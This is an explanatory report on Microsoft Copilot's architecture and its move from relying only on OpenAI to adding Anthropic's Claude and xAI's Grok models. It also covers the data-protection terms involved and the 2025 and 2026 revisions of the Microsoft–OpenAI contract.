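# Grok in Microsoft Copilot and Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI

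## How Copilot works and how it came to depend on OpenAI, 2019 to mid-2025

In September 2026 Microsoft began offering Grok, the family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI, inside Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where customers could already choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Quintet, 2026) dated the announcement to Saturday 12 September and described the release as a preview for some business users.

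Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for work. It drafts documents in Word, analyses figures in Excel, builds slides in PowerPoint and answers questions about a company's emails, files and meetings. It produces text using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to respond to the text it receives. Copilot launched with a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so Microsoft relied on OpenAI for this product from the start.

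Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several products. It sold the assistant for years as Microsoft 365 Copilot and by autumn 2026 was calling it Microsoft Copilot. GitHub Copilot is a separate product for programmers. Organisations use Copilot Studio to build their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Copilot and Office have also become harder to tell apart, because Microsoft put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot at its Ignite conference in November 2026, according to *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026).

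### Price and paid seats

In September 2025, a Copilot licence cost $30 per user per month on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Berry's *A Copilot Chat in Every Pot* (2025). Subscribers without the licence got Copilot Chat, which could use the web and files the user uploaded but could not access the company's mail, meetings and documents on its own. For some months, Copilot Chat also worked in a side panel of the Office apps. Microsoft removed it from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on 15 April 2026 and reserved model choice in those apps for licence holders, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. Therefore, only licence holders could see the menu in which Grok appeared five months later.

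The flat fee no longer covers everything. In July 2026 Microsoft added usage-based billing to Cowork, the part of Copilot that works through longer tasks. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for small businesses from 1 December, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month.

On 29 July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats. That is still the latest figure, because in October the company gave growth rates instead of new user numbers, as Millward noted. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October, so roughly one seat in sixteen had Copilot. At the list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, compared with total company revenue of $331 billion in the year to June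 2026. Actual receipts may differ a good deal, since Microsoft also sells Copilot within a larger bundle called E7.

### One request in Excel

Suppose a sales manager has a workbook of quarterly figures open in Excel. The manager asks Copilot to compare each region with the targets the team set at last week's meeting and to chart the gaps.

Excel passes the request to Copilot. The language model has no record of the meeting or the targets, so Copilot first adds information to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists the sources: the customer's work data, the web, and anything the user attaches.

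Copilot gets work data through a layer called Work IQ, which Patton (2026) described on Microsoft's behalf in *A closer look at Work IQ*. Its lowest level consists of the organisation's files, emails, chats and meetings, plus records from other business systems that the customer has connected. The level above, which Patton calls context, helps Copilot find the right item. A semantic index searches by meaning instead of matching words, so a search for "targets" can find a transcript in which everyone spoke of "goals". The index then passes on a limited set of candidates. Copilot also keeps a memory of instructions the user has saved and inferences from earlier chats. Existing permissions apply throughout, so if the manager has no right to open the board's minutes, Copilot should not draw on them either.

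The user can then let Copilot choose the model or pick GPT (OpenAI's family of models), Claude (Anthropic's) or Grok from a drop-down menu, provided that an administrator has allowed them, according to Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that 90 percent of Copilot queries use auto mode, which routes each task to a model according to quality, speed and cost (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The figure doesn't show how the queries divide among suppliers, and a supplier listed in the menu may get very little work if the router seldom selects its model. Microsoft also has its own family of models, MAI, and said on an earnings call in July 2026 that, by its own assessment, one of them gave quality comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at significantly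 lower cost.

The chosen model receives the enlarged prompt and Microsoft's standing instructions. It returns text, which may be an explanation for the manager, a formula, or a request to use one of the available tools. Microsoft's tools, rather than the model, edit the workbook by writing the formula into the cells and inserting the chart. In a longer task, the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step, and the cycle repeats. Early versions of Copilot mostly answered questions and drafted text. Microsoft made this wider ability to act in the file generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in April 2026, according to Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint*.

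In this chain, the outside supplier contributes only the model. Microsoft owns the app, the index, the memory, the router, the standing instructions and the tools, and it stores the customer's data. Nadella, the chief executive, has drawn a strong conclusion from this, saying on the July call that Microsoft was building a system separate from any one model family, in which "every model is substitutable" (transcript published by Microsoft). *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that he also called models "an input" on that call.

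This describes the software accurately enough, but it describes the product less well, because a replacement model that handles spreadsheets badly will give bad answers however good the data it receives. When Copilot was a month old, Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* described the quality of its text as much like that of any other application using GPT-4. Microsoft's layers controlled what went into the model and what happened afterwards, but OpenAI's model wrote the text. Microsoft could replace that model without making Copilot worse only once someone other than OpenAI had one about as good.

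### The routes by which a model reaches Copilot

Microsoft can connect a model to this chain in several ways, which differ in where the customer's data go and whose contract protects them.

The oldest arrangement is for Microsoft to run the model itself on Azure, its cloud computing business. It could do this with OpenAI's models because its agreements with OpenAI licensed it to use them. The data then stay within what Microsoft calls the Microsoft 365 service boundary, the protected zone that also holds the customer's mail and documents, and the administrator does not have to approve an outside company.

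Otherwise the model's maker runs it, and Copilot sends it requests over an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software communicate with another's. If the maker is a subprocessor, it handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's data protection terms. Subprocessors are common, and their work ranges from powering data centres to completing tasks in Copilot, according to Windows Central. Customers using Grok get the same privacy and security commitments that cover the rest of Copilot, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026). (SpaceXAI is Microsoft's later name for xAI, which became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.) Administrators can allow or block the supplier.

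The initial setting of that switch matters a great deal in practice, because a model that is off by default reaches only the customers whose administrators turn it on. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, Anthropic became a subprocessor in January 2026, and Microsoft turned Claude on by default for commercial customers outside the European Union, the UK and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Microsoft applied the same rule when Claude came to document editing in Word that spring, according to its notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2026). Shintaku reported that Grok, by contrast, was off by default everywhere and available only to members of Microsoft's Frontier program. The program lets customers try Copilot features before general release, and Hurst (2025) announced its extension beyond organisations in *Microsoft Frontier Program expands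 to individual Microsoft subscribers*.

Copilot now gets OpenAI's models by both routes. When GPT-5.6 reached Copilot in July 2026, Microsoft both served it natively and called it through OpenAI's API, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot to get GPT-5.6 default model* (Tarre, 2026). Shintaku's September list of Copilot's suppliers therefore includes OpenAI twice, once as hosted and once as a subprocessor.

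A maker can also supply its model under its own terms, which leaves the customer responsible for much more. Claude was first offered in Copilot this way, until 7 January 2026. Microsoft warned customers that their data would be processed outside all Microsoft-managed environments and audit controls. Anthropic's commercial terms applied instead of Microsoft's customer agreements. Microsoft's commitments on where data resides, its service guarantees and its Customer Copyright Commitment (a promise to defend customers sued by rights holders over an AI product's output) also did not apply. To enable Claude, a Global administrator had to select Anthropic as an AI provider in the Copilot settings, agree to the terms and allow the provider. The connection could then take up to a few hours.

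xAI's models entered Copilot Studio on a similar footing. Microsoft told customers there that xAI hosted Grok 4.1 Fast outside Microsoft's environments and that they would have a separate relationship with xAI, though it added that xAI would neither retain their data nor train models on them. An administrator had to allow xAI for the whole organisation first and then for each environment, a partitioned workspace in which a team builds its agents. Microsoft offered the model to US customers only. It also cautioned that neither Claude nor Grok in Copilot Studio had met FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Shintaku paraphrased the older arrangement for Grok as "use at your own risk".

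When a supplier moves from separate terms to subprocessor status, the contract changes more than how the model is hosted. The supplier can accept all of Microsoft's data protection terms and still run its model on servers elsewhere. Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio, for example, still listed Claude among models hosted outside Microsoft after Anthropic had become a subprocessor. For most customers the contract is probably what matters. In Europe location matters too, because of the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process its European business customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Claude in Copilot Studio was outside the Boundary for much of 2026, so customers who needed that commitment had to give it up or do without the model.

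Grok's preview went further and excluded the EU, EFTA and the UK altogether, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026). The UK is not part of the EU Data Boundary, so the Boundary cannot fully explain the exclusion.

### The partnership with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with little to sell. It invested more in 2021. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft announced that it would invest billions of dollars more over several years. Press reports put the amount at $10 billion.

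Microsoft provided computing power in exchange for OpenAI's technology. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing to train its models and committed to using Azure. Microsoft gained the right to build the models into its own products, and Azure was the only large cloud platform where other companies could get them. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a fixed share of its revenue, 20 percent according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

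Under the contract, the exclusive arrangement would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. That benchmark is hard to gauge, as Ars Technica observed, so the most valuable part of Microsoft's position depended on an event that the parties might not agree had happened. The exclusivity began to loosen before any such event, in January 2025, when Microsoft exchanged its exclusive claim on OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. The companies rewrote the wider contract in October 2025 and April 2026.

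The partnership made Microsoft rely on OpenAI in two ways. Microsoft needs OpenAI's models to run products such as Copilot (supply reliance), and it needs OpenAI's money, both its payments for Azure and a share of its sales (revenue reliance). Adding Grok or Claude to Copilot can reduce supply reliance but not revenue reliance. Microsoft could in principle stop using OpenAI's models and still have OpenAI as one of its largest customers.

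Microsoft's accounts partly show how large a customer OpenAI is. Microsoft reports its commercial backlog, the value of signed contracts that it has not yet counted as revenue. On a call in July 2026, it put this at $678 billion, up 84 percent in a year, or 25 percent without OpenAI. The whole backlog a year earlier must therefore have been about $368 billion. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, growth of 25 percent would bring everyone else's contracts to about $460 billion, which leaves roughly $217 billion, or nearly a third of the total, as the minimum for OpenAI. OpenAI's share of current cloud revenue is smaller, since Microsoft said on the same call that nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the companies developing frontier models.

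Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI for models also had a limit. Microsoft held a licence and ran the models on its own machines, so a dispute with OpenAI would not have shut down Copilot immediately. But in those years Microsoft could not build the next model to the same standard by itself.

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI was most visible in Copilot. Microsoft announced the product in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and began selling it to large companies that November. TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 Copilot features and architecture explained* attributed its language model to an "exclusive partnership" with OpenAI. The partnership served Microsoft well for a time. In *Microsoft Taps Elon Musk-Led xAI’s Grok To Diversify AI Stack*, Shanthi M wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI's models had helped the company move quickly to the front of the AI industry.

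In December 2024, about a year after the launch, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the effort, that Microsoft was working to add its own and other companies' models to Copilot. The sources said Microsoft was concerned about cost and speed for business users and wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

The concern about cost came from how Microsoft sold Copilot. Customers paid $30 a month per user regardless of use, but every answer took up time on expensive chips, so heavier use reduced Microsoft's margin on each seat. Very large models also tend to be slow, and their extra ability adds little to simple requests such as sorting a column. Using smaller models for these requests would reduce both cost and delay, and Microsoft could build or adapt such models itself, without involving a rival laboratory. Cost and speed were therefore reasons to use OpenAI's largest models less, while the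 fear of depending on one supplier was a reason to have a second supplier of comparable quality.

The evidence for that fear is thinner and mostly second-hand. In September 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, was still citing conflicting reports about Microsoft's motives. Some said Microsoft wanted protection against depending too much on OpenAI, while others said Claude had done better in Microsoft's own tests. Both may be true, though Microsoft gave neither as its official explanation.

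By then Microsoft had diversified quite openly on Azure. In May 2025 it added Grok to the models that developers could rent there, a catalogue of some 1,900 according to Axios' *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (2025). This catalogue commits Microsoft to very little, because the customer picks the model, builds something with it and finds out whether it works. Microsoft moved more slowly with Copilot, where it has to stand behind the answers itself. When it announced the addition of Claude that September, Microsoft (2025) still assured customers that Copilot would "continue to be powered by OpenAI’s latest models".

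## September 2025 to April 2026: Anthropic's Claude is added to Copilot

On 24 September 2025, Anthropic became Copilot's first outside model supplier besides OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it competes with OpenAI for business customers. Microsoft began by offering two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4.1.

Opus 4.1 became an option in Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes long reports from the web and from the user's emails, files, chats and meetings. Until then Researcher had used OpenAI's reasoning models. In Copilot Studio, organisations could build agents on either Claude model. They could also use both suppliers' models in one system, with Claude handling one step and GPT the next.

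At launch, Claude was available in Researcher only to customers in the Frontier program who had Copilot licences, and an administrator first had to accept Anthropic's terms and switch it on.

### Why Microsoft chose Claude

Microsoft said publicly that it added Claude to give customers choice and the best AI from across the industry. Nadella claimed more than that in a remark ITPro quoted in its headline, *Satya Nadella says "our multi-model approach goes beyond choice"*.

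The press had already offered another explanation, that Claude was better at some tasks. Before the launch, The Information's *Microsoft to Buy AI From Anthropic in Partial Shift From OpenAI* cited two people involved in the work, who said Microsoft would pay for Anthropic's technology to run some features in the Office apps. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Leans on AI From Anthropic Rather Than OpenAI*, Microsoft's developers had reportedly found that Claude Sonnet 4 was better than OpenAI's models at automating financial functions in Excel and made more attractive PowerPoint slides from simple prompts. The sources said it beat even GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, "in subtle but important ways". The Decoder similarly reported that GPT-5 improved on its predecessors but Claude remained ahead in certain areas.

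These are impressions relayed by unnamed sources, not published measurements, and the look of a slide is partly a matter of taste. They make it plausible that Claude was good enough for Office work, but we can't judge from them how large its lead was.

Microsoft could run OpenAI's models on its own machines under licence, but it had to buy access to Claude. TechRepublic and The Decoder both reported that it would do so through Amazon Web Services, the main competitor of Azure. TechRepublic added that Microsoft did not plan to charge customers more. Microsoft was therefore taking on a new expense, part of which would probably go to Amazon, while still collecting $30 per user. Saving money seems an unlikely motive, but the arrangement fits either of the other reported motives, better answers or insurance against trouble with OpenAI.

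Claude was reportedly good at spreadsheets and slides, but Microsoft first added it to a research agent and a tool for building agents, and only later to the Office apps. By the time Microsoft rewrote the contract terms that winter, its list of products using Claude included Agent Mode in Excel, which edits a workbook over several steps, and separate agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

### Anthropic becomes a subprocessor

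The original contract was a poor fit for a product in everyday use because every customer had to accept Anthropic's terms as well as Microsoft's, and a cautious legal department could reasonably refuse. Microsoft replaced it by making Anthropic a subprocessor. Microsoft added a new switch to administrators' settings on 8 December 2025. The switch took effect on 7 January 2026, when Microsoft also retired the old opt-in. Microsoft expected the change to reach all eligible organisations by the end of February.

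The table sets the new terms beside those in Microsoft's earlier guidance.

| | September 2025 to 7 January 2026 | From 7 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract covering customer data | Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing addendum | Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum |
| Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment | Did not apply | Applied in Copilot and Copilot Studio |
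| Where Claude ran | Outside Microsoft's environments | Still on Anthropic's servers |
| EU Data Boundary | Outside | Outside |
| Initial setting | Off | On for most commercial customers; off in the EU, EFTA and the UK |

Directions on Microsoft (2026) explained that, under the new contract, Copilot still sent data from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mainly in the United States, whereas OpenAI's models ran on Azure.

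Microsoft left Claude off by default in Europe because Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary and, where they applied, Microsoft's commitments to process data within particular countries. If Claude had been on by default, Copilot could have sent a German company's documents to America without anyone at the company agreeing to it. Instead, an administrator had to make that decision. Directions on Microsoft warned that Anthropic's status as a subprocessor might still not be enough for some companies subject to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, or for those with strict internal rules.

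The switch also reset earlier choices, so an organisation in the EU, EFTA or the UK that had accepted Anthropic's terms in the autumn had to opt in again under Microsoft's terms, or its users would lose Claude. Government customers did not have the switch because Claude in Copilot lacked FedRAMP certification.

Elsewhere, Claude was on unless an administrator turned it off. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, saw a potential problem for any commercial customer with regulatory or data residency requirements. A Canadian bank or an Australian insurer, for instance, might have rules about where its data could go, and would have to notice the new setting and turn it off. Some European customers got a similar default on 4 May 2026, when a separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint took effect, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. Claude joined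 the EU Data Boundary only in November 2026.

Microsoft used the subprocessor arrangement again in 2026, for Grok and for the OpenAI models it called through OpenAI's API. It probably did so because automatic model selection works badly without it. If each supplier had its own terms, Copilot could send a customer's request only to companies whose contracts the customer had signed, and the legal protection for an answer would depend on which model produced it. Under subprocessor terms, the customer has one contract whichever model answers. Microsoft can also add a supplier without first getting a licence to run its model or finding capacity for it on Azure.

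Microsoft also warned in its January guidance that some features would work only with Anthropic enabled. Claude had entered Copilot as an alternative to OpenAI's models, and customers who declined it had lost little, but those who kept declining it would go without these features.

### Copilot Cowork

In March 2026 Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic. A user gives Cowork a whole task, such as preparing a quarterly review. Cowork breaks the task into steps, draws on the user's files and messages, and works for minutes or hours, during which the user can watch, redirect or stop it. Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* described it as a research preview for a limited set of customers, with wider access through the Frontier program later that month.

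Anthropic seems to have supplied more for Copilot Cowork than it did for Researcher. Microsoft wrote that it had brought in "the technology that powers Claude Cowork", Anthropic's own agent for office tasks. That phrase may cover part of the software that plans and manages a long task as well as the model. Microsoft supplied Work IQ, the permissions and the security controls. Nadella's later claim that every model is substitutable is harder to apply to Copilot Cowork as it stood at launch than to a chat answer, because replacing the model in a tool designed around one supplier's way of working may require a good deal of rebuilding.

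The same announcement brought Claude into Copilot's main chat, again through the Frontier program. Datta (2026) noted in *Microsoft adds AI agents powered by Anthropic to Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Claude had previously been available in Researcher and Excel. Microsoft now presented the mix of suppliers as a selling point. It criticised AI tools that "lock users into a single vendor's models", a phrase that also fairly described Copilot until the previous September. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, called Copilot "model diverse by design" in Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*.

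Althoff also reported that paid Copilot seats had grown by more than 160 percent in a year and that the number of daily users had increased tenfold. Little of this growth can be credited to Claude. The latest quarter Microsoft had reported by then ended in December 2025, before Claude was on by default anywhere, so customers were buying a product that still ran almost entirely on OpenAI's models.

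### One company's model checks another's

On 30 March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, which used models from both suppliers to produce a single report. GPT planned the research, looked for sources and wrote a draft. Before the user saw the draft, Claude checked whether the sources were reliable, the report was complete and the evidence supported its claims. Critique ran by default when the user left the model choice on auto, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026).

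A companion feature, Council, has each model write a full report independently, then shows where the two reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. This alerts users when the models disagree, but it requires two reports for every question. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that users would have to turn Council on themselves.

Models from two companies may make different mistakes, which is the argument for using both. A model that has misread a source may misread it again when it checks its own work, and a model with different training is more likely to catch the error. A second model helps less when both have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages.

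Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports. longform.social's *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026) reported that Researcher with Critique beat the best earlier results by 7.0 points, or 13.8 percent, with the largest improvement, 3.33 points, in the breadth and depth of analysis. The earlier system, from the AI search company Perplexity, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, according to TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes*. Those margins imply scores of roughly 58 for Microsoft and 51 for Perplexity.

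This is a respectable lead, but Microsoft ran the test itself and compared two whole products. Researcher and Perplexity's system differ in how they search and instruct their models, as well as in whether a second model checks the draft, so the seven points can't all be attributed to Claude's review. The result also doesn't show that the reviewer had to come from another company. That would require a comparison with a version of Researcher in which one OpenAI model reviewed another's draft.

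Claude's review in Critique improved the report without making OpenAI any less necessary to it. GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it, so the feature needs both companies, and trouble at either one interrupts it until Microsoft changes the design. Microsoft could presumably put another model in either role. Where Claude is offered as an alternative in a menu, Copilot can carry on without OpenAI.

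Most customers had to wait for Critique. Microsoft (2026) initially planned general release for July 2026, and Microsoft later moved the date to December on its roadmap.

### The agreement between Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

While Anthropic was becoming a larger supplier to Copilot, it also became a large customer of Azure. On 18 November 2025 it announced an agreement with Microsoft and the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, while Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* (2025). *Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic AI Pact* (Waters, 2025) gave the same figures for the purchase and for Nvidia's investment.

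Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) quoted Nadella's summary: "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other." The agreement also added Claude to Azure's catalogue for developers, making Claude the only leading model available on all three of the largest clouds. But Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider, and the Claude models in Copilot still ran on Amazon's and Google's machines when the new data terms took effect two months later.

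Anthropic's commitment has turned out to be larger than the announced sum. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, commits it to spending at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, due "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the period as November 2026 to June 2033 and calculates an average of about $6.7 billion a year. The contract dates from November 2025, so the companies have presumably enlarged the original purchase.

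Anthropic can cancel the whole contract only if Microsoft breaches it, but it can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft therefore has to build or rent the capacity before it can collect the money. Sean noted that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

The contract slightly reduces Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI for revenue. OpenAI must have accounted for at least about $217 billion of Microsoft's backlog in mid-2026, and the $44.9 billion is about a fifth of that. The new revenue also comes from an AI developer, so a slump in demand for AI could hurt both customers at once.

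Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment for the quarter to June 2026. That is more than three months of Copilot fees at the list price, although the gain, unlike seat fees, may not recur.

Microsoft and Anthropic also compete. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus described its relations with Microsoft, Amazon and Google as "multifaceted and complex". All three sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, use its models and offer their own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete with it better.

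Microsoft struck this deal within weeks of revising its contract with OpenAI in October 2025. Axios credited the revision with opening the way to deals with other companies. OpenAI had also signed one, with Amazon, before Anthropic's announcement.

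## October 2025 and April 2026: Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite their contract

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the first revision on 28 October 2025, about five weeks after Microsoft added Claude to Copilot and three weeks before the Anthropic agreement. They announced the second on 27 April 2026. Both times they described the terms in a short joint statement, and the press has reported some of the figures they left out.

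### The terms before October 2025

Microsoft (2025) had last summarised the contract that January. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models in products like Copilot and Azure's exclusivity on OpenAI's API both ran through 2030. The revenue share, under which each company paid the other part of certain sales, also ran through 2030. Microsoft had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give it the chance to supply new computing capacity before going elsewhere.

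The AGI clause made the arrangement less secure than the dates suggest. OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. After such a declaration, Microsoft could keep the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. It ran the same risk if the technology reached a set level of profit. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

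Losing access to new models would have been serious for Copilot even if the old ones had kept working. In April 2026, Nadella told investors that Agent Mode in Excel "kind of didn't work until it started working", and that a better model made the difference. In early 2025, Copilot had no second supplier to provide one.

### The October 2025 agreement

The October agreement accompanied a reorganisation in which OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft supported the change. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same text, which valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the company. These figures imply that OpenAI as a whole was worth $500 billion. Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 percent if OpenAI's recent funding rounds had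 not diluted it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion since 2019, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, so on paper its stake was worth about ten times what it had put in.

OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but the companies did not say over what period. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could order computing from Amazon, Oracle or anyone else without asking Microsoft. The $250 billion order probably accounts for most of OpenAI's share of the backlog that Microsoft reported the following summer.

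Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than before. They also covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies left undefined. They did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

The companies set a shorter term for research IP, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. It includes models that OpenAI keeps for research or internal use. Microsoft's access to research IP would end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to everything excluded from this category, including model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and the models' weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training. With the weights and the code, Microsoft can run a finished model on its own machines and adapt it, which is what Copilot needs. Losing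 the research IP would mainly hurt Microsoft's efforts to build its own models.

If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft, though it would make the payments over a longer period than before.

Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits on the computing involved. Tom's Hardware thought this meant Microsoft might have to throttle such a system deliberately, but conceded that the clause was unclear. The companies said the thresholds were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so the clause probably did little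 to restrain Microsoft at first, though training runs have grown quickly and the companies published no number.

OpenAI gained the right to develop products with other companies. Those that customers reached through an API had to run on Azure, but the rest could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and it could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria.

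The October 2025 agreement loosened the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI in computing, but it did nearly the opposite for Copilot. Microsoft gained two more years of access to OpenAI's models and no longer risked losing the newest ones just because OpenAI's board declared AGI.

### What exclusivity restricted

After October, Microsoft still had the only licence to OpenAI's technology, and Azure was still the only cloud that could run OpenAI's API, apart from the exception for national security.

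The companies had to spell out the second right in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a large deal with Amazon. Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* later recounted. Amazon would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. (It has no connection with Microsoft's early-access program of the same name.)

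In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure remained the only cloud to host "stateless" APIs for OpenAI's models. A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so each request must include everything the model needs. Developers ordinarily use language models this way. Stateless calls to OpenAI models from customers of the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure, and OpenAI would host Frontier there too. Microsoft would get its share of the revenue, because the agreement had always covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies.

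These terms all restricted OpenAI and the clouds that compete with Azure, and none obliged Microsoft to use only OpenAI's models. The January 2025 summary included Microsoft's right to put OpenAI's technology in Copilot but no duty to keep other technology out. Microsoft's conduct is better evidence than the wording that it was free to use other models. It offered Grok on Azure in May 2025 and Claude in Copilot in September 2025, before either revision of the contract.

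Microsoft's right to add outside models to Copilot therefore did not come from the new contracts. The only known restriction on its own choice of technology concerned AGI. Axios may have been correct that the October revision made deals with other companies possible, but only about other kinds of deal, such as developing AGI with a partner.

Exclusivity may still have affected Microsoft's choices for commercial reasons. While Azure was the only large cloud with OpenAI's models, every company that wanted to build on GPT was a potential Azure customer, and Microsoft also had a good reason to promote GPT in its own products. That incentive weakened in April.

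### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft again published identical terms. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, with a cap on the total.

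Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the core of the deal as Microsoft giving up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in return for no longer paying a revenue share on the OpenAI products it resold on its cloud. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft got the worse of it, since its shares fell by about 3 percent that day while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly, according to The Next Web. Within days Amazon was offering GPT-5.4 on its cloud and expected to add GPT-5.5 in the coming weeks, according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*.

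Microsoft remained OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products would launch first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. Read literally, this exception lets OpenAI launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support those features. The Next Web's paraphrase replaced "and" with "or", which would make it much easier for OpenAI to launch elsewhere first. Both copies of the companies' statement use "and", but it is hard to see why anyone would word the exception that way on purpose.

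The amendment also made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them. The Next Web reported that the amendment removed the AGI clause entirely. The joint statement supports this for the payments, and Microsoft's licence to models and products already extended past AGI. The statement does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's access to the research IP, which AGI may still end.

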